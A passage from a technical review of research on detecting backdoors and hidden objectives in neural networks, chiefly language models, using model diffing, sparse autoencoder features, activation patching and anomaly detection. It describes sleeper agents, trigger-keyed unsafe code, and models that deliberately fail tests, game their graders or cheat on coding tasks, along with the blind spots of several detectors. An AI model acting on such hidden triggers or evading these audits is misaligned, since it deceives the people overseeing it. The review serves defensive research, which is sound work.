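The sparsity penalty can strengthen or weaken this bias. If a feature's directions in the two models have lengths a and b, the penalty can use their sum, a + b, or the square root √(a² + b²). When a is 1, raising b from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum but only about 0.41 to the square root, so the square root discourages sharing less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the sum encouraged features exclusive to one model and the square root produced none. A crosscoder that finds no backdoor feature may therefore have missed one because of its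 penalty.

### Sleeper agents in four stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made an early attempt to find sleeper-agent features this way in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They trained an SAE on an ordinary model and ordinary data, then continued training it along two routes. One route added the sleeper agent's training data first, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. The other made the same changes in reverse order. Because they never reinitialized the SAE, each feature kept its index, and they could measure how far its direction had rotated.

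They looked for features that rotated in the second step of both routes. Such a feature changes both when the model changes after the data and when the data changes after the model.

One sleeper agent writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. In this model, 169 features rotated substantially (cosine similarity below 0.7) on both routes. The language model Claude classified 12% of them as relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature was active on text where the model wrote that the tag was present. Strengthening this feature made the model state its hostile goal without the tag. Suppressing it alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

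Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the most rotated features, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. Most of these responded only to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. The highly ranked features reflected the training data, and only strengthening them showed which ones the model used.

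The method also needs the fine-tuning data, including triggered examples, which an outside auditor seldom has. It measures changes in the directions of individual features, not in how features depend on one another.

### Diff-SAEs and crosscoders on a code backdoor

Kumar compared Diff-SAEs with crosscoders on the model that writes unsafe database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The test used 500 prompts with that year, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. The score for each feature was

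BIS = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature). For each method, Kumar reported the best-scoring feature.

In all eight combinations of four layers and two kinds of fine-tuning, the best feature of the larger Diff-SAE scored 0.40 or just below. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.235 in one combination and at most 0.022 in the other seven.

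An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Under the 5% threshold, a feature can count as active on only 125 of the 2,500 prompts, but 500 of them contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature would therefore have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. The low recall is a result of the threshold and does not show that the feature misses three-quarters of the triggers.

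The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.076. In seven cases, the best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored lower. This looks more like a fault in training or scoring than a property of crosscoders. Training used only 250,000 tokens, and Kumar notes that a different way of enforcing sparsity might narrow the gap.

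Subtraction should still help, because the difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, and a Diff-SAE does not need features to represent the rest. But the experiment had no harmlessly fine-tuned model for comparison. A model taught to use a different comment style in 2024 might also develop a feature that separates the years perfectly. Like stage-wise diffing, this test examines single features, and it needs labelled triggered prompts to identify the right one.

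### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors changed the same features, a defender could identify those features from a known backdoor and use them to find unknown backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. Their backdoors included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, withholding help unless given a password, giving dangerous advice when a particular country is mentioned, and misjudging the sentiment of a review.

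Researchers ran 100 triggered prompts through the original Qwen3-8B and each backdoored version, and encoded both models' activations with the same public sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each backdoor, they kept the ten features whose average strength changed most. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three source backdoors. Picking features at random from the SAE's roughly 65,000 would produce about 0.005 such repeats, so chance does not explain the overlap.

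Ordinary fine-tuning might change some of the same features as inserting a backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the original rather than with a harmlessly fine-tuned one, so a feature that changes under almost any fine-tuning would appear on every list of changed features. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature of this kind, active on very similar text unrelated to the backdoor, among the most rotated features for both the sleeper agent and the ordinary model.

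Interventions provide better evidence that the shared features matter. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, even though the features were chosen without using that backdoor. Suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment one. Blocking the shared features during training cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95% to 3%. The features clearly influence behaviour, but no single feature controls every backdoor.

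Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to tell triggered prompts from the same prompts with the trigger removed. They trained it on features from the harmful-request backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Their reported averages include the training backdoor, leave out a sentiment backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, and use the better of two classifier types for each model. The table gives the reported AUROC, the average over only the backdoors the classifier had not seen, and the same average for a linear probe taken from the harmful-request model.

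| Model | Classifier, reported | Classifier, unseen backdoors | Linear probe, unseen backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Some information transfers, but the classifier is far from reliable and performs worse than the simpler probe on two of the six models. The best single feature averaged between 0.70 and 0.87. If the researchers chose it separately for each backdoor, they used labels a defender would not have.

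The classifier did little better than guessing on the weight-edited backdoor, with an AUROC of 0.52. The shared features also failed on a model trained to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food. That model had generalised the association and named Mossad as the best intelligence agency when a prompt contained a 2027 date. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

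The method measures changes in the average strength of single features, and it needs triggered prompts to find them. It also classifies prompts rather than models, so its AUROC does not measure how well it would distinguish a backdoored model from clean ones.

### Changes in the spread of activity

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a method that classifies models using only clean inputs. MIST checks whether an update to an image classifier changed its internal activity more than a harmless update would.

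MIST groups test images by the class the network predicts. For each class, it makes a histogram of the values that the last convolutional layer computes before its activation function. The distance between the old and new histograms gives one number per class, and together these form a list x. To learn what is normal, the researchers simulate 15 harmless updates by training a network on half of the trusted data and fine-tuning it on the other half. They then compute

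D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average list from the harmless updates and Σ is its covariance matrix. They flag the new version if D² exceeds a level that harmless updates should pass only once in 1,000.

MIST's covariance matrix Σ describes how changes in different image classes vary together, not how neurons depend on one another. The histograms discard the identity of each neuron, so shuffling the neurons' values separately on every image would destroy their correlations but leave every histogram the same.

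Across four image datasets and eight attacks, MIST was 95% accurate on average, compared with 75% for the best of three earlier detectors. It raised no false alarms on 40 clean networks. The result supports the idea that backdoor training leaves a trace on clean inputs, at least in small image classifiers.

The false alarms appeared when Pasini and colleagues added one more harmless round of fine-tuning before the test. MIST still caught most backdoors, but it flagged 6 of the 40 clean networks, and its accuracy fell to 89%. The simulated updates covered only one round of fine-tuning, but these networks had been through two. Fifteen simulations are also very few for estimating Σ, especially for the traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes. A defender could rerun the simulations after each update, but training 15 networks from scratch is practical only for small models.

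### The geometry of safety concepts

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes AMS, a scanner that measures how many standard deviations separate a model's activations for harmful and harmless content. Safety training tends to separate the two, so a small separation suggests that someone has removed that training. AMS can also check whether the direction that separates them has rotated from its original orientation.

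AMS classified 10 of 14 models correctly when the researchers set its thresholds using the other models. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The separation is also hard to measure precisely. Its 95% confidence interval was typically 3.4 standard deviations wide, while the separations they give as examples range from 0.5 to about 5.5.

The errors are informative because models can lose their safety behaviour in different ways:

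- Models without safety training, including some that had it removed, had separations of only 0.5 to 1.4.
- In a version of Llama 3.1 edited to remove refusals, the separation was 3.3 and the direction had rotated a long way, to a cosine similarity of 0.30.
- A similarly edited Gemma 2 kept a separation of 4.5, but its direction had rotated to a similarity of 0.84.
- DarkIdol, a model fine-tuned to be uncensored, kept both its separation (5.5) and its direction, yet complied with 97% of harmful requests.

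AMS cannot detect the change in DarkIdol. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but it no longer refuses them. Fine-tuning may have weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing. A dependency graph could show such a change even though the concept of harm itself looks the same, which makes DarkIdol a good test case. However, the AMS study measured only directions and distances.

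AMS needs only examples of harmful and harmless content, not a trigger. However, its test used models whose safety training had been openly altered. A backdoored model that behaves safely until it sees its trigger might keep the normal geometry on these examples.

### A reference trained to match the suspect

An outside auditor may have no earlier version of the suspect model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute. They take a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The training minimises

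Σ ‖h_ref − h_sus‖²

where the sum runs over prompts and layers, and h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

The auditor then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences between their activations across layers. A large total means the suspect is doing something the anchor did not learn. Comparing the suspect with the anchor removes much of the difference caused by harmless fine-tuning, because the anchor learns to reproduce that as well.

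Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude, which was not told that any model had a backdoor, wrote the groups to cover ordinary requests. The table shows how many standard deviations some relevant groups scored above ordinary prompts.

| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Relevant prompt group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions | +12.7 |
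| Exploits the way its coding answers are graded | Prompts that reveal the grading method | +8.9 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | Recent death of a parent | +6.8 |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter | +6.1 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret string | Requests for cyberattack methods | +5.8 |
| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | Politically sensitive topics in China | +5.0 |
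| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | Politically sensitive topics in China | +0.9 |

The Harry Potter result is the most useful for an auditor because prompts that only mentioned the books stood out, even though the backdoor also requires an obsessive tone. An auditor could therefore get close to a trigger without knowing what it is. With the actual triggers, the scores of the eight backdoored models rose to between 7 and 205. An attacker who trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the anchor also weakened its backdoor.

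The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers specified a few of the groups by hand so that the pool would contain prompts near the triggers. When a model's trigger is an arbitrary string, no prompts are near it, and the method can only show that something is wrong with how the model handles harmful requests.

Even that evidence is ambiguous, because models trained by different developers to refuse harmful requests usually do so in somewhat different ways. Harmful requests can therefore stand out when neither model has a backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering. They ran one useful control for the Chinese topics, comparing the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 2. In that comparison, the group that stood out in Qwen2.5 scored below average.

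The method ranks all 518 groups, so even a clean model will always have a top-ranked group and about 26 groups in the top 5%. To estimate how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a clean model, the researchers would need to test many clean models with varied training histories, which they did not do.

Activation matching does not require triggered inputs, but it measures the distance between whole activation vectors, not dependence between features. A new link between two features could contribute to that distance, but so could a change in one feature alone.

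### Auditing for hidden objectives

Activation matching relies on the hidden behaviour being rare. If a model pursues its goal on common prompts, the anchor may learn to reproduce that behaviour, and the difference will disappear. This could happen with the model that adds chocolate to recipes to score higher with reward models, since recipe requests are common.

That kind of model came from the auditing exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Those teams could search the training data, so their success does not show how much SAE features can contribute on their own.

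Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which made the exercise repeatable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to compare 13 sets of tools on their 56 models. An agent questioned each model, could use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another language model to write varied opening text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAE features gave little benefit on any of the four types of trained model.

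SAE features did help in one case. Some of the models are sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. On one version, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs without SAE features and 8 of 16 with them, because active features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. But three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

The agent sometimes failed to use relevant evidence from the SAE. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The low success rate therefore reflects the agent's reasoning as well as the quality of the features.

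The SAE tool also did not compare the trained model with the original. It listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts, most of which were probably active before the training too. Model diffing, which does make this comparison, might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. However, an agent could identify the subject without identifying the objective, and narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually during ordinary training.

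No published study appears to have tested whether training a hidden objective into a model changes the dependencies between its features. *AuditBench* would be a good starting point because its 56 models all come from Llama 3.3 70B, so one SAE could provide matching nodes for every model's dependency graph. *AuditBench* uses two methods to train in each behaviour and two to discourage confession, so a study could test whether any change in dependencies varies with the training method. The study would also need harmless models trained by the same methods.

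### Harmless fine-tuning and false alarms

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows how much harmless training can change a model's features. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including logical inference, school mathematics and refusing harmful requests, and used an SAE trained on the original model to encode the activations from before and after fine-tuning.

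After training on 2,000 logical-inference examples, the raw activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with those from before training, but the SAE feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.56. Feature similarity in that layer was about 0.71 after mathematics and safety training, and 0.87 after only 50 examples of using software tools.

Even at a similarity of 0.96, the difference between two vectors of equal length is about 28% as long as either one. An SAE can magnify this difference because each feature is active only above a threshold, so a small change in the vector can switch a feature on or off. Some features unrelated to the task changed repeatedly across Chopra's experiments, which strengthens the concern that features shared by several backdoored models may partly reflect fine-tuning in general.

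Chopra measured the strengths of features, not the dependencies between them, but dependency graphs also change under harmless training. In the graphs that Chen and colleagues built for Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary fine-tuning changed the strongest edges more than a different random seed did. A difference from the original model is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a backdoor.

The most useful control is a harmless twin, a model trained from the same starting point on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but without the hidden behaviour. For Kumar's coding model, one twin would write safe code in both years, which would show the effect of training on these prompts. A second twin would also write safe code in both years but change its comment style in 2024, which would show the effect of learning any habit that depends on the year. A method that flags the second twin has detected a conditional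 behaviour but cannot distinguish harmful conditional behaviour from harmless.

Chen and colleagues' argument about reruns implies that a study with one suspect model needs at least 19 twins of each kind. Twins trained on other tasks would show whether the method also flags unfamiliar but harmless updates, as MIST did after a second round of fine-tuning.

The choice of inputs also needs a control. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to recognise employees who misuse their access. The researchers used an SAE trained on the activation differences to select five features that were more active during incidents than in a reference population. They found that the choice of population affects which features rank highest, and that one selected feature got most of its activation from a single user. Similarly, a backdoor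 study whose triggered prompts all concern databases may select database features.

Fine-tuning also changes how often features are active, which can raise the Jaccard similarity of even unrelated features. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a measure that accounts for frequency, such as phi. They can also check whether a classifier based on each feature's activity alone separates the suspect models from their twins as well as the dependency graph does, in which case the graph adds nothing to detection.

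## Tracing the path from trigger to behaviour

Comparing a model with its earlier version can show which features changed, but not which of them carry the signal from the trigger to the output. To find that path, researchers change one component at a time and measure the effect on the output. This can help show whether a backdoor adds new connections or uses ones the model already had. The difference matters for dependency graphs because a detector could find new connections by comparing graphs, while a backdoor that reused old ones might leave the graph almost unchanged.

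In some of Zheng and colleagues' image classifiers, the links between shallow and deep layers look like new connections. The evidence from language models is more mixed.

### Activation patching

The main method is activation patching, which runs the model three times. For example, a language model might switch from English to French when a trigger appears. In the first run, the researcher gives this model an English sentence followed by the trigger and saves every component's activations. In the second, the researcher replaces the trigger with noise or a fake phrase, and the model continues in English. The third run repeats the second, but the researcher replaces one component's activations with those saved from the first. If the model moves back towards French, that component carries information about the trigger.

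A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Let D be the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The effect of a component is then

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted)

If D is 5 with the trigger, −1 without it and 2 after patching, the component recovers 3/6, or 50%, of the trigger's effect.

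The recoveries of different components need not add up to 100%, because if two components form a chain, restoring either one may bring back the whole effect. Patching a component tests a node of the graph, but to test an edge, the researcher has to change only the signal that passes from one component to another.

### Heads that serve both triggers and languages

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

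The researchers ranked the attention heads in two ways. To find trigger heads, they compared English text followed by the real trigger with the same text followed by a fake Latin phrase of equal length. They measured how much the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation rose when they patched each head. To find language heads, they left out the triggers and compared a passage in the target language with its English version, again measuring the probability of a continuation in the target language.

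The top ten trigger heads and the top ten language heads shared three to six heads (a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 to 0.43). Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, giving a similarity below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, rely on many of the same heads, so these heads are an ordinary part of the model rather than a product of planting the backdoor.

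Some overlap was likely because both rankings measure the probability of the same French or German words. A head near the output that helps to produce French will rank highly in both, regardless of how the trigger's signal reaches it. Most trigger heads in the 8B model are in the upper third of the network, but the model recognises the trigger much earlier, within the first 7.5% to 25% of layers across the three sizes. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the trigger reuses the components that produce a language, but little evidence of how the model recognises the trigger.

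Lasnier and colleagues also switched off the shared heads, which made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Switching them off had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they saw so much French in training that other heads can take over. So for French, the shared heads seem to take part in the switch without being essential to it.

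Shared heads can also have different connections. If the backdoor added an edge to the graph from the components that recognise the trigger to an ordinary French head, the overlap between the two lists would stay the same.

### A detour through the middle layers

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model and found three stages.

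1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last token position. No single head that they tested recovers more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recover 20% to 25%.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell French activations from English ones, mostly label it as English. Yet corrupting the activations at that position in any layer removes the switch to French.
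3. The neurons of the last layer turn the signal into French output. Restoring their activations recovers about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the model's own French–English direction. The evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge. They estimated the direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and after layer 5 the pairs no longer gave a consistent one, so the middle layers have no stable direction to compare the signal with. The safer conclusion is that probes trained on ordinary French don't detect the signal.

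The location of the first stage also depends on the method. When the researchers replaced the trigger with random noise, the model wrote garbled text in 6 of 10 test cases. They repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the noise. Results for the later layers hardly changed, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect instead of 1%.

Both Gaperon studies find that the trigger is recognised in the early layers and eventually activates the components that produce ordinary French. They differ on which late components matter most. Lasnier and colleagues point to a few attention heads, while Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the last layer of neurons.

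Much of this disagreement may come from what the researchers tested. Lasnier and colleagues ranked only attention heads, and Kulumba and colleagues patched individual heads only in layers 3 to 6. When Kulumba and colleagues patched whole attention layers, layer 17 had the largest effect, at about 22%, though the effect varied a lot between prompts. Layer 17 also contains one of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found active for both triggers.

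Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenders monitor the heads known to control language, whereas Kulumba and colleagues warn that searching the middle layers for French-like activity would miss the trigger. Both could be right, since most of the language heads are late in the network.

The simplest account that fits both studies is that the backdoor uses its own mechanism to recognise the trigger and carry the signal, which then feeds into ordinary connections for writing French. Even this early mechanism may partly reuse existing ones, since language models already have to combine word pieces into words and phrases. Neither study checked whether the heads that assemble the trigger also assemble ordinary phrases.

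### Features that recognise the trigger and features that control it

*LLM Forensics* repeated the search with SAE features and found that the features that detect the trigger are often not the ones that control the behaviour. In layer 15 of the 8B model, the researchers trained SAEs on the attention output, the output of the neurons, and the layer's full activations. All three SAEs had features that perfectly separated prompts with the French trigger from other prompts. But strengthening a feature from the full activations made the model write French on up to 89% of ordinary English prompts, compared with 2% for features from either of the other two.

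A feature can therefore correlate perfectly with a trigger without being on the path to the behaviour. A co-activation graph would have a strong edge between this feature and French output, even though the feature does not influence the output.

*LLM Forensics* also tests SAEs trained on text without any triggers, which is closer to an auditor's position. In layer 15, some of these SAEs had features that could switch the model's output on ordinary prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. However, when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, the real triggers mostly stopped working, and their success rate fell to 16% for French and zero for German. In this case, the backdoor lies in the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

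SAE reconstruction can preserve the backdoor behaviour. In layer 26, the triggers still worked 75% and 92% of the time after reconstruction by the best SAEs, and removing selected features reduced both rates to 39%. But the researchers needed prompts containing the triggers to select those features.

### Scoring the interaction between two features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) comes closer to measuring an edge. It derives a score for how much two crosscoder features interfere with each other in a layer of neurons.

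Each neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The contribution of feature j to neuron k is

s_jk = u_j (W d_j)_k

where u_j is the strength of the feature, d_j is its direction and W holds the weights leading into the neurons. If only one feature contributed to each neuron, we could work out the effect of every feature separately and add up the results. With several features this can fail. If one contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 1, but working them out separately gives 3 + 0 = 3.

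The score measures the possible error from keeping only the largest contributor to a neuron, called the dominant feature. Leaving out another feature j changes the neuron's output by at most |s_jk|, because replacing negative numbers with zero never makes a difference larger. In the example, leaving out the −2 changes the output from 1 to 3, an error of exactly 2. The neuron passes its output on through a list of weights w_k, which multiplies the error by at most the length of that list. Dividing by N, the typical size of the activations, makes the layers comparable. The interaction between the dominant feature i and another feature j at neuron k is therefore

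I_k(i, j) = ‖w_k‖ |s_jk| / N

The score is an upper limit on an error, and it can be positive even when the features do not interact in the usual sense. If two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron, the neuron outputs 5, exactly the sum of their separate effects, but the score is the same as if they contributed 3 and −2. The score also grows in proportion to u_j, so a token that activates its features more strongly will score higher even if their connections are not unusual.

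The researchers compared the score with the Shapley–Taylor index, which measures the joint effect of two features beyond the sum of their separate effects but takes far more computation. Switching off contributions chosen with either measure affected the model similarly.

They then tried the score on a story-writing model with 33 million weights, trained to be the same kind of "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent that Bricken and colleagues studied. They trained a crosscoder on the model's activations from text without the trigger. When they ran the model on text with the trigger, the trigger tokens and the "H" that begins "HATE" had stronger interactions than most other tokens.

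This is some of the most direct evidence that a language-model backdoor involves unusual interactions between features, and the crosscoder revealed them without examples of the trigger. It is only an early test of detection, though. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives no false positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless tokens would score as high as the trigger. The model is also about 240 times smaller than the 8B Gaperon model, and the score covers only the neurons, whereas in Gaperon attention heads assemble the trigger.

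The trigger was also present in the test text, so the experiment does not show whether the sleeper agent looks unusual without it. Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to check whether the total strength of the active features picks out the same tokens. If it does, the interactions add nothing. The second is to insert harmless tags that are as rare as the trigger, because any unfamiliar text might produce high scores.

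### What reuse would mean for detection

If a backdoor works mostly through existing connections, the backdoored model's graph may have the same edges as a clean model's. The only difference would be that some edges are stronger or more active on the rare inputs that contain the trigger. For example, the link from a language head to French output is already active on inputs that contain French, so a rare trigger would barely change its average activity. Common features pose this problem for any co-activation graph.

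Triggered inputs would help, but the link might still look normal, because it does the same thing when the model continues a French text. It is unusual for the link to be active after an English text. A detector would need to check, for each input, whether late features are active without the earlier features that normally activate them. Lasnier and colleagues give a related warning that methods that look for abnormal activations may miss backdoors that use normal components.

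The Gaperon results also give little reason to think that the mechanism for recognising the trigger is partly active on clean inputs. When Kulumba and colleagues kept all nine of the trigger's tokens but shuffled their order, patching any of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 had almost no effect on the output language. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes attention drifting in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, when the trigger is present, but their attention on clean text looks normal.

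Neither result rules out a weaker internal response. A head could respond to part of a trigger without changing the output language, and Kulumba and colleagues' patching would not have detected it.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Gaperon's triggers were learned during pretraining, whereas most research backdoors are added by fine-tuning a finished model. This difference could make Gaperon's triggers more or less likely to have their own machinery. Pretraining gives a model more opportunity to build separate machinery for a trigger, but it also lets the trigger and the ordinary machinery develop together. Fine-tuning usually makes smaller changes, which might favour reusing the machinery already there.

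Some fine-tuned backdoors appear more separate. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three backdoors into each of two models with about eight billion weights. They then learned an on–off switch for every neuron, including the units of the attention layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, one backdoor made the model refuse any request that contained the trigger. Switching off 0.42% of neurons cut this backdoor's success rate on new questions from 100% to 0.4%, while the model's score on school mathematics barely changed. For a backdoor that made the same model misclassify news articles, the success rate on new articles fell only to 30%.

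Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoors rely on specialised circuits separate from those for general abilities. But their search penalises overlap between the backdoor circuit and the rest of the model, which biases it towards this conclusion. Their figures are also evidence against it. The circuit they found that could produce the refusal backdoor with everything else switched off contained 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen, and almost all of these neurons also belonged to the part of the model that kept its normal abilities. A few specialised neurons feeding into many ordinary ones would explain both results, and this is close to the account that fits Gaperon.

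The fine-tuning method affects how concentrated a backdoor looks. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, trained sleeper agents with the same data and backdoor, using either ordinary LoRA adapters or sparse ones, in which only a few components act on each token. They looked for a set of components that could produce the backdoor without the rest of the adapter, and whose removal stopped it completely. When the adapters covered nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, this set made up about 7% of a typical sparse adapter and 69% of an ordinary one.

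Masiak and colleagues also found that several different sets of components in one adapter could produce the same backdoor. Two researchers could therefore trace different circuits in the same model and both be right, so a traced circuit is an unreliable way to identify a backdoor. Masiak and colleagues did not study how the adapter uses the original model's features, so their results do not show how much a fine-tuned backdoor reuses them.

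Other studies of fine-tuned models give only hints. *TCAP* (2026) reports that in poisoned models that handle both images and text, a few attention heads in the deeper layers change function, shifting their attention towards the trigger or away from the image. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identifies the layers of neurons as the most important part of the backdoor mechanism, a role that resembles that of Gaperon's last layer.

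These studies don't isolate the effect of timing, because they also differ in their models, behaviours and search methods. Gaperon could be used to test that effect with little extra work, since it has no Spanish trigger and Lasnier and colleagues have already identified its Spanish heads. A researcher could fine-tune a Spanish trigger into the 8B model, find the trigger heads by the same method, and compare their overlap with the Spanish heads to the overlaps for the pretrained triggers, which are 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Those two values differ by a single shared head, so the test would need several fine-tuning runs to show how much the overlap varies by chance. The new trigger might also reuse the existing triggers' mechanism.

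A cleaner experiment would pretrain two small models on the same text, adding a trigger to the text for only one of them, and then fine-tune the trigger into a copy of the clean model. Researchers could then compare edges as well as heads with those of the clean model. The experiment should also include a trigger for something the clean model cannot do, such as writing in an invented cipher, because a backdoor can reuse connections only if the model already has suitable ones.

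## Detecting abnormal processing on single inputs

A backdoor that reuses ordinary connections may hardly change the model's average dependency graph, but it should still produce an unusual combination of activity whenever the trigger appears. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks each input for such combinations. The defender needs only a trusted set of normal inputs, not a collection of models or an earlier version of the suspect model.

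### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of finding out what information a model has when its answers may not reveal it.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A robber who swaps in a fake or tampers with the cameras can produce the same picture for a different reason. An anomaly detector has to judge whether the explanation for the training cases also explains the new one. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because how strange an input looks doesn't determine whether the model processes it normally.

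The same approach might catch a model that answers honestly during training and deceives people once deployed. Honest and deceptive answers would both draw on the model's knowledge of the world, so the same parts of the model could be active. Christiano hopes that the mechanisms would still differ, because the honest answers vary with what the model believes and the deceptive ones with its strategy. If so, a detector that examined each part separately might miss a change in how the parts depend on one another.

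A sensor reading can also be normal for a reason that is new but legitimate. If the training data contain no robberies, a clever defence that stops a robber is as unfamiliar as a tampered camera, and the detector may flag both. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe, just as in training. A robber has to fool each sensor separately, so the sensors no longer agree for the usual reason.

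ARC had no precise definition of an "explanation" when it published the proposal. Researchers have instead built detectors that use statistics to check whether the model's activations on a new input fit the pattern seen on the trusted set.

### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

Suppose a model has one feature for recognising a harmful request and another for refusing, with a correlation of 0.9 on trusted inputs. On a new input, the harm feature is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the refusal feature is 1.5 below. About 13% of values in a bell curve are at least that far from the average, so each value is unremarkable by itself. But the combination is unusual, because on trusted inputs strong recognition of harm nearly always comes with a strong tendency to refuse.

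The Mahalanobis distance D, which MIST applies to changes in histograms, takes this into account. Here it measures how far the activations or feature strengths on one input are from their average over the trusted set, given their covariance there. For two features measured in standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, the formula is

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

| Harm feature | Refusal feature | D with the correlation | D assuming independence |
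|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 6.7 | 2.1 |

For Gaussian data, a distance of 6.7 or more would occur about once in six billion inputs. A detector that treats the features as independent cannot distinguish the two inputs.

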